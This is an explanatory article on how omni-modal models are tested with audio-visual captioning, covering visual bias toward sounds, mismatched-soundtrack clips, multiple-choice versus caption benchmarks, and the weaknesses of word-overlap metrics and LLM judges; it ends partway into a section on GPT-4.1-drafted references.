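# Audio-visual captioning as a test of omni-modal models, and instructions that ask for one modality at a time

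## Models that see and hear, and the task of describing a video

An omni-modal model is a language model that takes in video, sound and text together and answers in text, or sometimes in speech. Well-known examples are Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen-Omni series. Many papers call such systems audio-visual large language models. Researchers call each kind of input a modality, and the two that matter for video are the picture and the sound.

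Audio-visual captioning means writing a free-form description of what a clip shows and what a listener would hear in it. Developers use such captions to train other video models. Researchers also use the task to test perception, and *OmniCapBench* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Tencent and two universities, calls captioning an "ideal diagnostic task". If a siren sounds in the clip and the caption omits it, the model failed at some point between processing the soundtrack and writing the caption. A caption that does mention a sound is much weaker evidence that the model processed the audio, since a model can mention barking because the picture shows a dog with its mouth open.

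### From a clip to a sentence

The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that many experiments on this subject use, and its design follows the common outline.

Neural networks called encoders first turn the raw input into lists of numbers called vectors. The vision encoder cuts each sampled frame into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, computes a vector for each patch, and merges the vectors from every two-by-two group of neighbouring patches into one. The audio encoder works from a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. It produces one vector for roughly every 40 milliseconds of sound, or about 250 for ten seconds.

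A language model, for its part, works on tokens: words or pieces of words, each with a vector of its own. An adapter, a small trained network, converts the picture and sound vectors into the same format. From then on the model handles bits of picture, bits of sound and bits of text alike, as positions in one long sequence. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, write the sequence as

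$$E = [E_V, E_A, E_t]$$

with the picture first, then the sound, then the user's text. In practice many models interleave the first two. Qwen2.5-Omni cuts a clip into two-second chunks and puts each chunk's picture tokens ahead of its sound tokens.

The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every position collect information from other positions:

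$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

Each position has a query (a row of Q), a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The model multiplies a position's query with every key to get scores, and divides them by the square root of the key length $d_k$ to keep them in a workable range. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. The mask M is zero for the position itself and everything before it, and minus infinity for everything after it, so later positions get zero weight.

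After the last layer, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats. It generates a caption this way, and each token it picks can depend on the clip, the instruction and the caption so far.

When the instruction comes after the clip, the attention mask prevents the picture and sound positions from attending to it, so the model computes them in the same way whether the user asks about sights or sounds. An instruction to describe only the sound therefore leaves the whole clip in the input and can change only how later positions use it. The sound positions also carry information about the picture, because in the two-second layout they come after the picture tokens of the same moment and can attend to them at every layer. When the word "siren" appears in a caption, it may be based on the sound, the picture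 or the words just before it, and the finished sentence looks the same in each case.

Newer models keep the same overall design but change its components. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) drops the two-second chunks and aligns picture and sound by clock time. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) doubles the audio encoder's training data, from 20 to 40 million hours, and has each sound vector cover about 160 milliseconds. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (September 2026) adds a third encoder for the direction and distance of sounds. It also mixes attention layers with recurrent ones, which carry a fixed-size summary of everything earlier in the sequence. Information from the clip can therefore also reach the caption through the recurrent layers, which complicates any method that works by blocking attention.

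### One street, three instructions

Selvakumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a street scene. The clip shows a blue car and a woman walking a dog, but the only sound is the siren of an ambulance outside the frame. A tester can give a model three different instructions about this clip, and the model receives the full picture and soundtrack each time.

| Instruction | A correct caption mentions | An error would be |
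|---|---|---|
| "describe what you see and hear" | the car, the woman, the dog, the siren | engine noise or barking; no siren |
| "describe what you see" | the car, the woman, the dog | an ambulance in the street |
| "describe what you hear" | the siren | engine noise or barking; the colour of the car |

The first is a joint instruction and the other two are single-modality instructions. In the illustration, the model gets the joint instruction, reports a car engine and a barking dog, and misses the siren. The engine and the bark are hallucinations, which are statements that the clip does not support. The missing siren is an omission, and a caption can have either fault without the other. If an answer about sound mentions the colour of the car, the statement is true of the clip but comes from the modality that the instruction excluded. Researchers call this third fault leakage. The amount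 of leakage a test finds depends heavily on the exact wording of the prompt, according to *AVSCap* (2026).

The scene also shows why this matters. Selvakumar and colleagues have in mind a driverless car, which should respond to the sound of an ambulance before it comes into view.

### From AudioCaps to page-long descriptions

Research on describing video began with the picture, and for some years adding sound helped little. *AudioCaps* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2019) cites a video captioner whose BLEU-4 score rose only from 39.6 to 40.3 when it also received the soundtrack. BLEU-4 measures how many short runs of words a caption shares with captions written by people. The paper attributes the small gain partly to those human captions, which mostly described what their writers saw.

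Kim and colleagues' own dataset focuses on sound instead. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk listened to YouTube excerpts of about ten seconds and wrote a sentence on each, nine words long on average. They had a few word labels as hints and could consult the video as a last resort. Their instructions told them to leave out anything visible that made no sound, and to ignore the meaning of speech. Kim and colleagues also dropped all the music categories, reasoning that a listener without training can hardly tell a guitar from a banjo. The dataset has about 45,500 captions for 39,600 clips. One of the paper's examples resembles the siren scene: a caption written from the picture mentions a bus and some people walking by, while the caption written from the sound mentions a rumble, two people talking and a siren in the distance.

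AudioCaps became a standard source of reference captions, the descriptions testers use to score a model's output. Selvakumar and colleagues took their audio references from it. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write the visual references, then reviewed them and corrected them where necessary.

The choice of reference captions strongly affects which modality seems to matter. Kim and colleagues used CIDEr, another measure of overlap with human captions, to compare captioners that received only the picture with captioners that received only the sound. On MSR-VTT, an older video dataset, the picture-only captioner scored 36.8 and the best sound-only captioner scored 26.1. On AudioCaps, the sound-only captioner scored higher, at 50.9 to 42.7.

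Small captioners that combined both inputs followed, including AVCap in 2024 and LAVCap in 2025. Ishikawa, Manabe and colleagues (2025) tested LAVCap in *Listening Without Looking* and found that it depended mostly on the sound. They suspected that its training on AudioCaps was partly responsible. For the test clips, they made new reference captions that cover both picture and sound, with about 17 words each compared with about 10 in the AudioCaps originals. They also distinguished audio-visual captioning, which gives picture and sound equal standing, from "visually aware audio captioning", which uses the picture only to help describe the sound.

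General omni-modal models changed the scale of the captions. In *AVoCaDO*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Omni further on 107,000 long captions that describe sights and sounds in the order they occur. In an earlier pilot, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caption the same videos in two ways, once with picture and sound captioned separately and the two texts pasted together, and once with both captioned jointly. A judge model then answered questions about each video from the text alone. Its accuracy was 15.8% higher on average with the joint captions, and 27.8% higher on questions about which sight went with which sound. But joint captioning sometimes dropped content from one of the two streams, so for the training data they had Gemini describe picture and sound separately first, then merge the two descriptions with the video also provided.

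*Empowering Long-form Omni-modal Understanding with Robust Audio Perception* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much longer captions have become. Captions average 16 tokens in VALOR-1M, a collection of more than a million clips, and 184 in UGC-VideoCap, a set of a thousand user-made videos. In the paper's own dataset, they average 258. That dataset has three captions for every video, one for the picture, one for the sound and one for both, which match the three instructions above.

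Current models are far from perfect at describing videos. On Omni-Cloze, a fill-in-the-blank test of captions, the five models in the *Qwen3.8-Omni* report scored between 56 and 65. *OmniCapBench*, from October 2026, has 786 videos of up to five minutes and requires a structured list of characters, shots and timed sound events instead of a paragraph. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on sound events with 63.3 out of 100, but its score fell to 51.5 when it also had to match each sound to the right shot. The open-weight Qwen3-Omni-Instruct scored 41.7 and 13.3 on the same two measures.

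"Sound" means different things in these tests. Dialogue makes up 82% of the sound events in OmniCapBench, while the AudioCaps workers were told to ignore what speakers said. A model could transcribe speech very well and still miss a siren, so a good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of how the model would do on the other.

### Why a true sentence about a sound may be a guess

In ordinary video, the source of a sound is usually visible. Yan and colleagues sampled a thousand videos from each of several captioning datasets and had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the sound events by whether their source was visible. The average clip in VALOR-1M had 1.2 sounds with a visible source and 0.3 without. In VAST-27M, a larger collection, the averages were 1.1 and 0.3. If GPT-4o sorted them correctly, a viewer might be able to name about four in five of the sounds in these two datasets with the volume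 off.

On AudioCaps, the 2019 picture-only captioner reached more than four fifths of the sound-only captioner's score, although workers had written the reference captions mainly from the sound. Some of that score probably comes from stock phrases such as "a man speaks", which fit many clips. Question-and-answer tests have a similar weakness. *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (2026) reports that a model given only the picture and the question could solve a substantial share of the questions in Daily-Omni and OmniBench, two benchmarks that supposedly require sound. The model had sixteen tries at each question, so it will have solved a few by luck.

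One clip used by Selvakumar and colleagues shows a black bird on a wire with its beak open, and its AudioCaps reference mentions whistling and chirping. The caption "a bird is chirping" is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model used the soundtrack, because the model could have guessed the chirping from the picture. A clip like this, with its original sound, is an aligned video. To test whether the model uses the sound, testers make a mismatched video, which some papers call counterfactual, by giving the clip an unrelated soundtrack. In this case, the new soundtrack is a man talking over running water and some tapping. "Chirping" is now wrong, and nothing in the picture suggests the right answer. Off-screen sounds in natural video, such as a siren, would serve the same purpose, but they are rare and hard to collect in quantity.

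Another of their mismatched clips shows a helicopter flying over a city, but the soundtrack is a baby yelling and a child speaking. When asked what it could hear, Qwen2.5-Omni described the sound of the helicopter and called it "clear and distinct". It also mentioned a child speaking, so its answer reflected part of the real soundtrack. Researchers use the term "visual bias" for this reliance on the picture to answer questions about sound.

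When most sounds come from visible things, guessing them from the picture is usually right, so training on natural video will seldom penalise this bias. The mix of training data may add to the effect. In its main multimodal training stage, Qwen2.5-Omni received 800 billion tokens of image and video data, 300 billion of audio and 100 billion of video with sound. Qwen3.8-Omni received more audio (700 billion tokens) than images and silent video combined (500 billion), plus 300 billion tokens of video with sound. These ratios are only rough, because a token of sound and a token of picture cover different amounts of a clip, but they are a reason for caution in applying results from the older model to the newer one.

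## Why testers ask for a description instead of a multiple-choice answer

Most audio-visual benchmarks ask yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, such as "Is there a siren?", and a short script marks the answers. Selvakumar and colleagues asked for descriptions instead. They argued that models can often find the right option by superficial pattern matching, that many benchmarks mix perception with reasoning, and that a caption shows, in words anyone can read, what the model perceived and how it failed. The first two criticisms are fair for most existing benchmarks, but better questions can address much of them, and captions have problems of their own.

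### Right answers without the clip

*EvaOmni* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models can answer a benchmark question from its text alone. It gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Flash the questions and options from several benchmarks without picture or sound, ran each model twice, and counted a question only if all four answers were correct. On Daily-Omni, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday videos of 30 to 60 seconds, 28.4% of the questions met that standard. On *WorldSense* (2025), whose 3,173 questions were written to require both picture and sound, 14.4% did.

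Luck explains some of this. Four independent guesses among four options would all be right only 0.4% of the time, but a model tends to repeat its own guess, so for two models guessing blindly the figure might be about 6%. A shared preference for one option letter would raise it further. Hu and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as the share of flawed questions. Still, some questions can clearly be answered without the video. One in WorldSense asks for the order of steps in testing a fuel pump, and only one option describes a sensible procedure. Another asks for a swimmer's time at an earlier world championship, which a model may remember.

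Filtering helps only partly, because a filter catches only the shortcuts that the filtering model can find. The NJU-LINK Team began *OmniVideoBench* (2026) with about 2,500 questions, and required the options to match in length and tone and every wrong option to refer to something in the video. The team dropped about a thousand questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash could answer from the picture alone or the sound alone. It then removed or reworded those that DeepSeek-V3.1 could answer from the text, and kept 1,000 after a final check. Even so, Hu and colleagues' two models answered 16.0% of the questions correctly in all four text-only runs. One question that passed the filters asks why a video evokes peace and prosperity, and the correct option is the only one that mentions both the song's meaning and the visuals.

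Many questions also need no sound. *OmniReasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-Plus correctly answered between 44.9% and 68.8% of the questions in four earlier audio-visual benchmarks from the picture alone, including lucky guesses. On the paper's own questions, the same model scored 17.2% when it could choose from options and 8.7% when it had to write its own answer. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which also received the sound, scored 42.7% and 41.9%. If the questions with and without options are about equally hard, removing the options roughly halved the score of the model without sound and barely changed the score of the model with sound. This is probably the most direct support for open answers, although it concerns short answers to specific questions, not whole captions.

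Multiple-choice tests can avoid this weakness, however. For EvaOmni, Hu and colleagues had experts build the wrong options from sights and sounds in the video, then revised every question that a model could reliably answer without the full clip. Only 1.8% of the finished questions were answerable in the same text-only test.

### Wrong answers that could mean anything

The second complaint is that a wrong answer doesn't show which step the model got wrong. One OmniVideoBench question asks where a poster hangs relative to the person who deployed a character in a game. To answer it, a model has to read the poster, catch the spoken line, work out who said it and then picture the layout of the room. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the wrong wall, but it could have failed at any of these steps. By the annotators' count, questions in this benchmark take 5.68 steps on average. Selvakumar and colleagues, who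 wanted to measure perception on its own, object to Daily-Omni and WorldSense on the same grounds.

A caption gives the tester much more to examine than a multiple-choice answer. In one clip whose sound and picture didn't match, the soundtrack was several motor vehicles accelerating. When asked what it could hear, Qwen2.5-Omni described a man speaking into a microphone at a table with white flowers, a bottle of champagne and several wine glasses. The caption shows that the model invented the speech, left out the vehicles and described the picture. A yes-or-no question might have caught the invented speech, but testers wouldn't think to ask about champagne glasses in a question about sound.

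Hu and colleagues tried to get some of this information from multiple choice. In EvaOmni, the model must also mark when the relevant sights and sounds occur in the video. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 79.4% of the questions correctly, but the share falls to 41.8% if its time ranges for both picture and sound must also match the experts'. To match, the shared time must be at least half of the total time that the two sets of ranges cover. This identifies correct answers with poor evidence behind them, but it still can't show how the model interpreted the sound.

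### Does the picture mislead in AVHBench?

Selvakumar and colleagues had a different objection to AVHBench, which tests perception with hardly any reasoning. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2024) designed *AVHBench* to make models report things that one modality suggests and the other contradicts. They took short clips from AudioCaps and another captioning dataset and swapped the soundtracks in nearly half of them. One set of 2,290 questions has the form "Is the dog making sound in the audio?" The object is always visible, and it is making a sound in half of the cases.

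If seeing a silent dog makes a model report barking, removing the video should raise its accuracy. Selvakumar and colleagues report that accuracy on AVHBench instead fell from 75.6% to 73.0% without the video. They conclude that the video hardly misleads the model, and that AVHBench doesn't create enough conflict between video and sound to expose a bias.

The two averages don't support a conclusion that strong. On the half of the questions where the right answer is yes, the picture helps, because a visible dog makes barking more likely. Removing the video could lower a model's accuracy by 20 points on those questions and raise it by almost 15 on the questions about silent objects, and overall accuracy would fall by 2.6 points. Selvakumar and colleagues give no breakdown by answer, so we can't tell from their figures whether the picture misleads models a great deal or hardly at all. If they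 used all 2,290 questions, the gap is also only about twice its standard error, a measure of how much such a difference varies by chance.

There are signs that the picture does mislead models. *Devils in Question Relay* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an intervention against interference raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on these questions from 73.0% to 82.7%. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026) reports that feeding models more video frames makes them invent more sounds. In the original AVHBench tests, all six models did better on the sound questions without the video. But those models date from 2024 or earlier, and two of them answered yes to practically everything, so their results are weak evidence about newer models.

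The effect seems much larger in Selvakumar and colleagues' own captions than in the AVHBench figures, but this doesn't show that captions are the more sensitive test, because the clips differ as well as the format. Qwen2.5-Omni's score for audio fidelity, meaning how well a caption matches the reference for the sound, dropped from 60% on aligned clips to 23% on mismatched ones. The mismatched clips pair each picture with a soundtrack chosen to be as unlike it as possible. The caption scores therefore compare matching with conflicting sound, whereas the AVHBench figures compare having a picture with not having one.

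In fact, simple questions can expose the bias when the clips are right. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, took pairs of music clips for which one question, such as "Is there a cello sound?", has different answers. They combined each picture with each soundtrack, which gives four versions. For picture $u$ and soundtrack $v$, they measured how much more probable the model found the first clip's answer $g$ than the second clip's answer $g'$:

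$$m_{uv} = \log p(g \mid u, v) - \log p(g' \mid u, v)$$

The effect of the sound is the average change in this margin when only the soundtrack changes, and the effect of the picture is the average change when only the picture changes:

$$E_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{11} - m_{12}) + (m_{21} - m_{22})\right]$$

$$E_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{11} - m_{21}) + (m_{12} - m_{22})\right]$$

Their Shortcut Index is the picture's share of the total, $|E_V| / (|E_A| + |E_V|)$. For a question about sound it should be zero.

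If the margin is 3 for the first original clip, −3 for the second and 0 for both mixtures, the model answers both original clips correctly, so its accuracy on natural video is perfect. But the picture changes the margin as much as the sound does, so both effects equal 3 and the index is one half. Ma and Lin found an index close to one half in two model families, one built on Qwen2.5-Omni and the other MiniCPM-o 2.6. The main lesson of the AVHBench dispute is therefore to choose clips in which picture and sound disagree, which a tester can do with either format.

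### What a caption leaves out

The biggest problem with captions is that omissions are ambiguous. If a caption doesn't mention the siren, the model may have failed to identify it, or it may have identified it but left it out. Selvakumar and colleagues' results show that the second explanation is plausible. They decoded the model's intermediate layers at the sound positions into words. A judge model scored those words at 61.4% for covering the sounds in the reference, while captions for the same kind of clips scored 23%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since the caption score also penalises invented sounds, but much of what the captions left out was evidently present inside the model.

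Some models also seem to omit details to avoid errors. In *OmniCapBench*, 67% of what Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about people and objects was accurate, but it covered only 44% of what the reference contained, which the paper interprets as a conservative strategy. ByteDance's Seed2.0 listed almost no sound events and scored 4.5 out of 100 for finding them, but for the dialogue it did list, it matched speech to speaker better than any other model tested. A tester who saw only the first score might underestimate how well the model processes audio.

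Descriptions are also difficult to score consistently. In OmniCapBench, three judge models scored the same set of outputs as whole captions, and the average was 71 with the weakest judge, 83 with the middle one and 94 with the strongest. OmniCapBench argues that such scores mix comprehension with writing style, and that fluent prose can hide errors. Hu and colleagues chose multiple choice for EvaOmni partly because they think open-ended answers, which need a judge model, are not objective or convenient enough.

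How well a model follows instructions also affects its score. OmniCapBench leaves specialised captioners such as AVoCaDO out of its main comparison because their training on free-form text made them poor at producing the structured list it requires. Fixed questions have the same problem, since a model that doesn't give a clear yes or no loses marks for reasons unrelated to perception.

AVHBench offers a rare comparison of the two formats because it includes a captioning task with the same joint instruction that Selvakumar and colleagues used. PandaGPT did best on the sound questions, with 61.3% correct, while ChatBridge managed only 32.8%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. On captions, ChatBridge did better, scoring 33.1 on CIDEr, which measures overlap with reference captions, against 14.1 for PandaGPT. It also scored higher when GPT-4 graded the captions. Both models are old and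 neither was good at the task, but which one ranked higher depended on the format.

### When a fixed question is the better test

Multiple-choice questions are better for controlled comparisons. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 10,138 four-choice items, each posed in six ways, with the question content in text, pictures or sound and the options in one of the other two. A model might see a silent video of a tennis player hitting the ball three times, then have to choose the recording with exactly three hits. In another version, it chooses between written numbers. Because the content stays the same, a difference in accuracy can be attributed to the modality. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, did substantially worse when the content came as sound than as text. Free captions would make this comparison very difficult, since a model might write at length about the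 video and briefly about the recording. But XModBench doesn't play a clip's picture and soundtrack together, so it can't show whether one overrides the other.

Questions with fixed answers are also better for checking something a caption could easily omit. In *SVHalluc*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models on cooking videos, half of them with narration from a different video, and asked whether the speech described what was happening. Most of the open-weight models scored around 50% because they tended to say yes, even when the picture showed meat patties frying and the speech was about boiling noodles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.1%. The test exposed this habit because half of the correct answers were no. A caption might mention both the patties and the noodles without showing whether the model had noticed the mismatch.

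A description is the better test of what a model reports unprompted. The question "Is there a siren?" already mentions the siren, so the model only has to confirm it. Selvakumar and colleagues have in mind a driverless car, where nobody will be there to ask such questions. A description can also reveal errors that the tester didn't think to look for.

The two formats work well in sequence. A tester can ask for a caption first, then ask in a separate run about each sound it left out, along with an equal number of sounds that aren't in the clip. If the model reliably tells the real sounds from the absent ones, the caption left out something the model could identify. If it can't, the problem arises before captioning, in how the model processes the sound. This test requires clips whose sounds can't be guessed from the picture.

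## Scoring a caption against reference descriptions

A free-form caption has no single right wording, so most testers compare it with a reference caption. They either count the words the two texts share or have another language model judge how well the texts match. Neither method uses the clip itself, so both rely on the reference to describe it accurately.

### Counting shared words

BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, comes from machine translation. Let $p_n$ be the share of the caption's $n$-word runs that the reference contains, $c$ the number of words in the caption and $r$ the number in the reference. Then

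$$\text{BLEU-}N = \min\left(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_N\right)^{1/N}$$

The first factor lowers the score of captions that are shorter than the reference.

*AudioCapBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of captions for sound recordings, gives an example of how this goes wrong. The reference is "multiple explosions going off" and the caption is "fireworks exploding". The caption is a fair description, but it shares no word with the reference, so $p_1$ and the score are both zero. If another model wrote "multiple phones going off", three of its four words would match, and so would one of its three two-word runs. The lengths are equal, so this caption would get a BLEU-2 score of $\sqrt{3/4 \times 1/3} = 0.5$, much higher than the fair description's score, despite naming the wrong sound.

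METEOR also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem, so it would match "explosion" with "explosions". But common stemming software reduces "exploding" and "explosions" to different stems, so the fireworks caption would probably still score zero. CIDEr gives more weight to words that are rare across the references, so "siren" counts for more than "man". This makes it better at rewarding informative words, but only when the caption and the references use the same ones.

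Overlap scores become very hard to interpret when the references are hundreds of words long. *AVSCap* compared captions by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B with long references written by people. Gemini's captions scored 0.0032 on CIDEr and Qwen's scored 0.0007. If the paper uses the usual scaling, these would be 0.32 and 0.07 on the scale where the sound-only captioner of 2019 scored 50.9.

Much of this collapse probably comes from length. The common version of CIDEr multiplies the score by a factor that depends on the difference in word count:

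$$e^{-(c-r)^2/72}$$

A three-word difference in length lowers the score by about 12%, and a twenty-word difference lowers it by more than 99%. In one of the paper's examples, the reference has roughly 350 words and the caption by Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has about 150, so the length factor is practically zero whatever the caption contains. BLEU's length factor is less severe but would still remove about three quarters of the score.

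Gemini scored at least twice as high as the other model on every metric, with 0.153 against 0.074 on METEOR and 0.188 against 0.067 on BLEU-1, so *AVSCap* seems too harsh in describing the gaps as narrow and uninformative. Word overlap evidently separates a strong captioner from a weak one. But it doesn't show whether the weak one missed the sounds, missed the sights or just wrote less, and a test of two modalities has to distinguish between these.

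Overlap scores are less reliable for ranking models that are closer together. Qiu and colleagues tested 13 models on 1,000 recordings and also had GPT-4.1 judge the captions. Gemini 3 Flash came first on both METEOR and BLEU-4 but only fifth according to GPT-4.1. This doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was right, which would have to be checked by comparing its judgments with people's.

### A judge with two scores

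Selvakumar and colleagues did so for their own judge, Qwen3-32B, a text-only language model. They chose it over word overlap for the reasons above. They also rejected metrics that compare vectors of whole captions, because these largely fail to capture how words combine. For example, "a dog chases a chicken" and "a chicken chases a dog" would have similar vectors.

The judge receives a caption and a reference, reasons about the details, and returns a score from 0 to 1 with a short explanation. One prompt asks for audio fidelity and uses the AudioCaps sentence as the reference. Another asks for visual fidelity and uses a description of the picture. Each prompt includes four scored examples for the judge to imitate. These are the ones for audio:

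| Sounds in the reference | Sounds in the caption | Score |
|---|---|---|
| drilling, music, a man speaking | a drill, birds chirping, rustling, a sigh | 0.25 |
| a man laughing, then a baby crying | a baby possibly crying, unclear background noise | 0.50 |
| an engine running smoothly | the hum of an engine, wind | 0.80 |
| an engine revving repeatedly | an engine starting up with a loud rumble | 0.70 |

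In the drill example, the caption mostly describes pigeons on some grass, with rocks and a fence behind them, but the judge is supposed to consider only the sounds. Only one of the caption's four sounds matches one of the three in the reference, so the explanation lists two omissions (the music and the man) and three hallucinations (the birds, the rustling and the sigh).

The judge learns to imitate a general impression of quality, in which omissions and hallucinations both count but have no fixed weights. The score of 0.25 happens to equal the share of the caption's sounds that were right, but the other examples don't follow that rule. In the smooth-running engine example, half of the caption's sounds were right and the score is 0.80. An average audio fidelity of 23% therefore doesn't mean that the captions mentioned 23% of the sounds.

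Published scores for real captions show the same looseness. In one clip, a dog chases a chicken while a man laughs and then speaks. VideoLLaMA's caption left the man out and got 0.8. The explanation for the score included the missing laugh but not the missing speech. In another clip, a man speaks while paper crumples. MiniCPM-o's caption included the crinkling but not the man, and got 0.5. The dog clip has more sounds to get right, which might justify some of the difference, but a tester couldn't have predicted either score from the rubric.

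The baby example has a different problem, in that it counts a guess from the picture as a correctly identified sound. The caption says that the baby's mouth is open and that "it might be making a sound or crying". Such guesses are usually right on aligned clips, so a judge following this example will give credit there for sounds the model may not have detected in the audio. Qwen2.5-Omni's 60% on aligned clips is therefore a generous estimate of how well it used the soundtrack. Mismatched clips largely remove this credit.

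The visual prompt is more lenient than the audio prompt because only the visual one accepts "an accurate but high-level description of key details". In one example, a man walks into an office, is startled and throws up his arms. A caption that describes his clothes and the furniture but misses the whole incident still gets 0.6. Another example seems to contain a mistake. Its explanation lists patches of snow and the pigeons' varied colours as acceptable omissions, but the reference mentions neither. Because the rules and the kinds of reference differ, a visual score of 0.6 and an audio score of 0.6 don't mean that a model described sights and sounds equally well.

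Both prompts tell the judge to ignore the other modality. This makes sense for a joint instruction, where a good caption mentions both sights and sounds. But Selvakumar and colleagues used the same scores when they asked models to describe only the audio, so the audio score can't detect whether an answer also includes visual details. In the street scene with the ambulance, an answer that names the siren and then describes the blue car would get the same audio score as one that names only the siren.

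### Two raters and 200 captions

To check the judge, Selvakumar and colleagues had two graduate students rate 200 captions, half from aligned clips and half from mismatched ones. The students learned the same rubric and gave each caption an audio score and a visual score between 0 and 1. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.816 for audio and 0.732 for video.

These figures are Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the scores. Rank all the captions from worst to best by the judge's scores, then rank them again by the human scores. If no two captions tie and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of caption $i$, then

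$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. If the judge gave every caption 0.2 less than the students did, the correlation would still be perfect. The study is evidence that the judge can tell better captions from worse ones, but it doesn't confirm that the figures of 23% and 60% are accurate.

Mixing aligned and mismatched clips also makes a high correlation easier to reach. Suppose that the judge and the students agreed on only one thing, that every caption from an aligned clip was better than every caption from a mismatched one, and that their orders within each half were unrelated. Scale the ranks to run from 0 to 1. The two halves then have average ranks of 1/4 and 3/4, which gives a variance of 1/16 between the halves, out of a total variance of 1/12. The correlation would be

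$$\rho = \frac{1/16}{1/12} = 0.75$$

Real scores overlap between the halves, so the true boost must be smaller than this. It should also affect mainly the audio scores, since a wrong soundtrack barely changes how well a model describes the picture. That might be why the audio correlation is the higher of the two. Selvakumar and colleagues don't report how closely the two students agreed, or the correlation within each half, which would settle the question.

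A more basic limit is that the students worked from the same texts as the judge and never watched or listened to the clips. Selvakumar and colleagues did this for consistency with the automated scoring and to keep the method scalable. The study therefore tests whether the judge compares two texts as a person would, which the judge seems to do fairly well, but not whether the scores reflect how accurately a caption describes the clip. If a caption mentions a real sound that the reference leaves out, the judge and the students will all mark it down, and their agreement will look like evidence that the judge is accurate.

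### Real sounds that count as hallucinations

The example with the reference "a vehicle engine running smoothly" shows how this can happen. The caption describes the inside of a car, apparently in motion, and mentions the engine and the wind outside. The explanation labels the wind a hallucination because the reference doesn't mention it. But wind noise is common in a moving car, and someone summing up a recording in five words might well leave it out. The judge can't check whether the recording contains wind, and the example teaches it to treat sounds missing from the reference as hallucinations.

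AudioCaps references make this error more likely because they are short and leave out what people say. If a model correctly reports someone's words, the judge can't confirm them from the reference. Selvakumar and colleagues used clips with five captions each, which together would cover more of the sounds. They averaged all five when they chose the mismatched soundtracks, but their prompt for the judge has a slot for only one reference caption, and every example in it contains a single sentence.

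The paper argues for using AudioCaps on practical grounds, since human descriptions of sound are scarce and expensive. It doesn't directly address sounds that the AudioCaps captions leave out, but this problem affects the level of the scores much more than the main comparison. The references for aligned and mismatched clips come from the same dataset and should be about equally incomplete. Missing sounds would therefore lower both averages and are unlikely to explain a drop from 60% to 23%.

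Comparisons between models are more vulnerable because models differ in how much they write. Qiu and colleagues had their judge give separate scores out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and the absence of hallucination. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than GPT-4o's audio model on completeness (6.4 against 5.1) but lower on absence of hallucination (5.4 against 6.3). Qiu and colleagues attribute this to detail, since a model that describes more will also make more up. Incomplete references would produce the same pattern even if Gemini had made nothing up, because a longer caption contains more true details that no reference mentions. Qiu and colleagues define a hallucination as something that isn't in the audio, but their judge is given only the references, so its scores can't distinguish between these two explanations. They acknowledge that the references may not cover every valid description.

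The separate scores do at least reveal the opposite strategy, which is to write short, generic captions. GPT-4o's smaller audio model did this, leaving little that the judge could mark as hallucinated. It scored 7.9 for avoiding hallucinations, the best of the 13 models, but 1.6 for accuracy and 1.4 for completeness.

*G-VEval* (2024), a GPT-4o judge for image and video captions, has even stricter instructions. When it has only references to go by, its prompt includes the statement that human annotators penalised "excess information", which encourages it to mark down extra detail whether or not it is true.

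Longer references reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *AVSCap*, human annotators described each clip segment by segment, and a second group checked the descriptions for omissions. The 350-word reference mentioned above is one of the printed examples and describes a film scene in which a man tries to stop a helicopter from taking off. It includes details as small as the sun's flare on the cockpit glass and the sound of a footstep on concrete, but it ends as another man runs across a roof. Captions by two models continue with the helicopter crashing and then an end screen with the words "subscribe" and "watch more". The models are related, but they are unlikely to have both invented the same end screen, so the crash is surely in the clip. A judge that penalised content missing from the reference would count the most dramatic moment of the scene as a hallucination.

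An obvious remedy is to give the judge the recording as well as the caption. *AVCap* (2026) does this with an audio model, which rates four things from 0 to 5: sounds that aren't in the recording, sounds that the caption leaves out, sounds that it describes wrongly, and the level of detail. A caption would then get credit for mentioning wind that is in the recording. But the scores also depend on how accurately the model recognises sounds. It gets no picture that could mislead it, but it does read the caption, and a confident mention of wind might lead it to mistake a hiss for wind. *BRACE* (2025) is a benchmark for reference-free scoring methods, and one part of it tests whether they detect invented content in captions. A tester would need to run that kind of check before replacing references with an audio model.

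### References drafted by GPT-4.1, and a judge from the Qwen family

GPT-4.1 drafted the visual references, so a caption's visual score partly measures how closely the caption agrees with GPT-4.1. Selvakumar and colleagues point out that they reviewed the drafts, and say that AudioCaps scenes are simple enough for GPT-4.1 to need few corrections.

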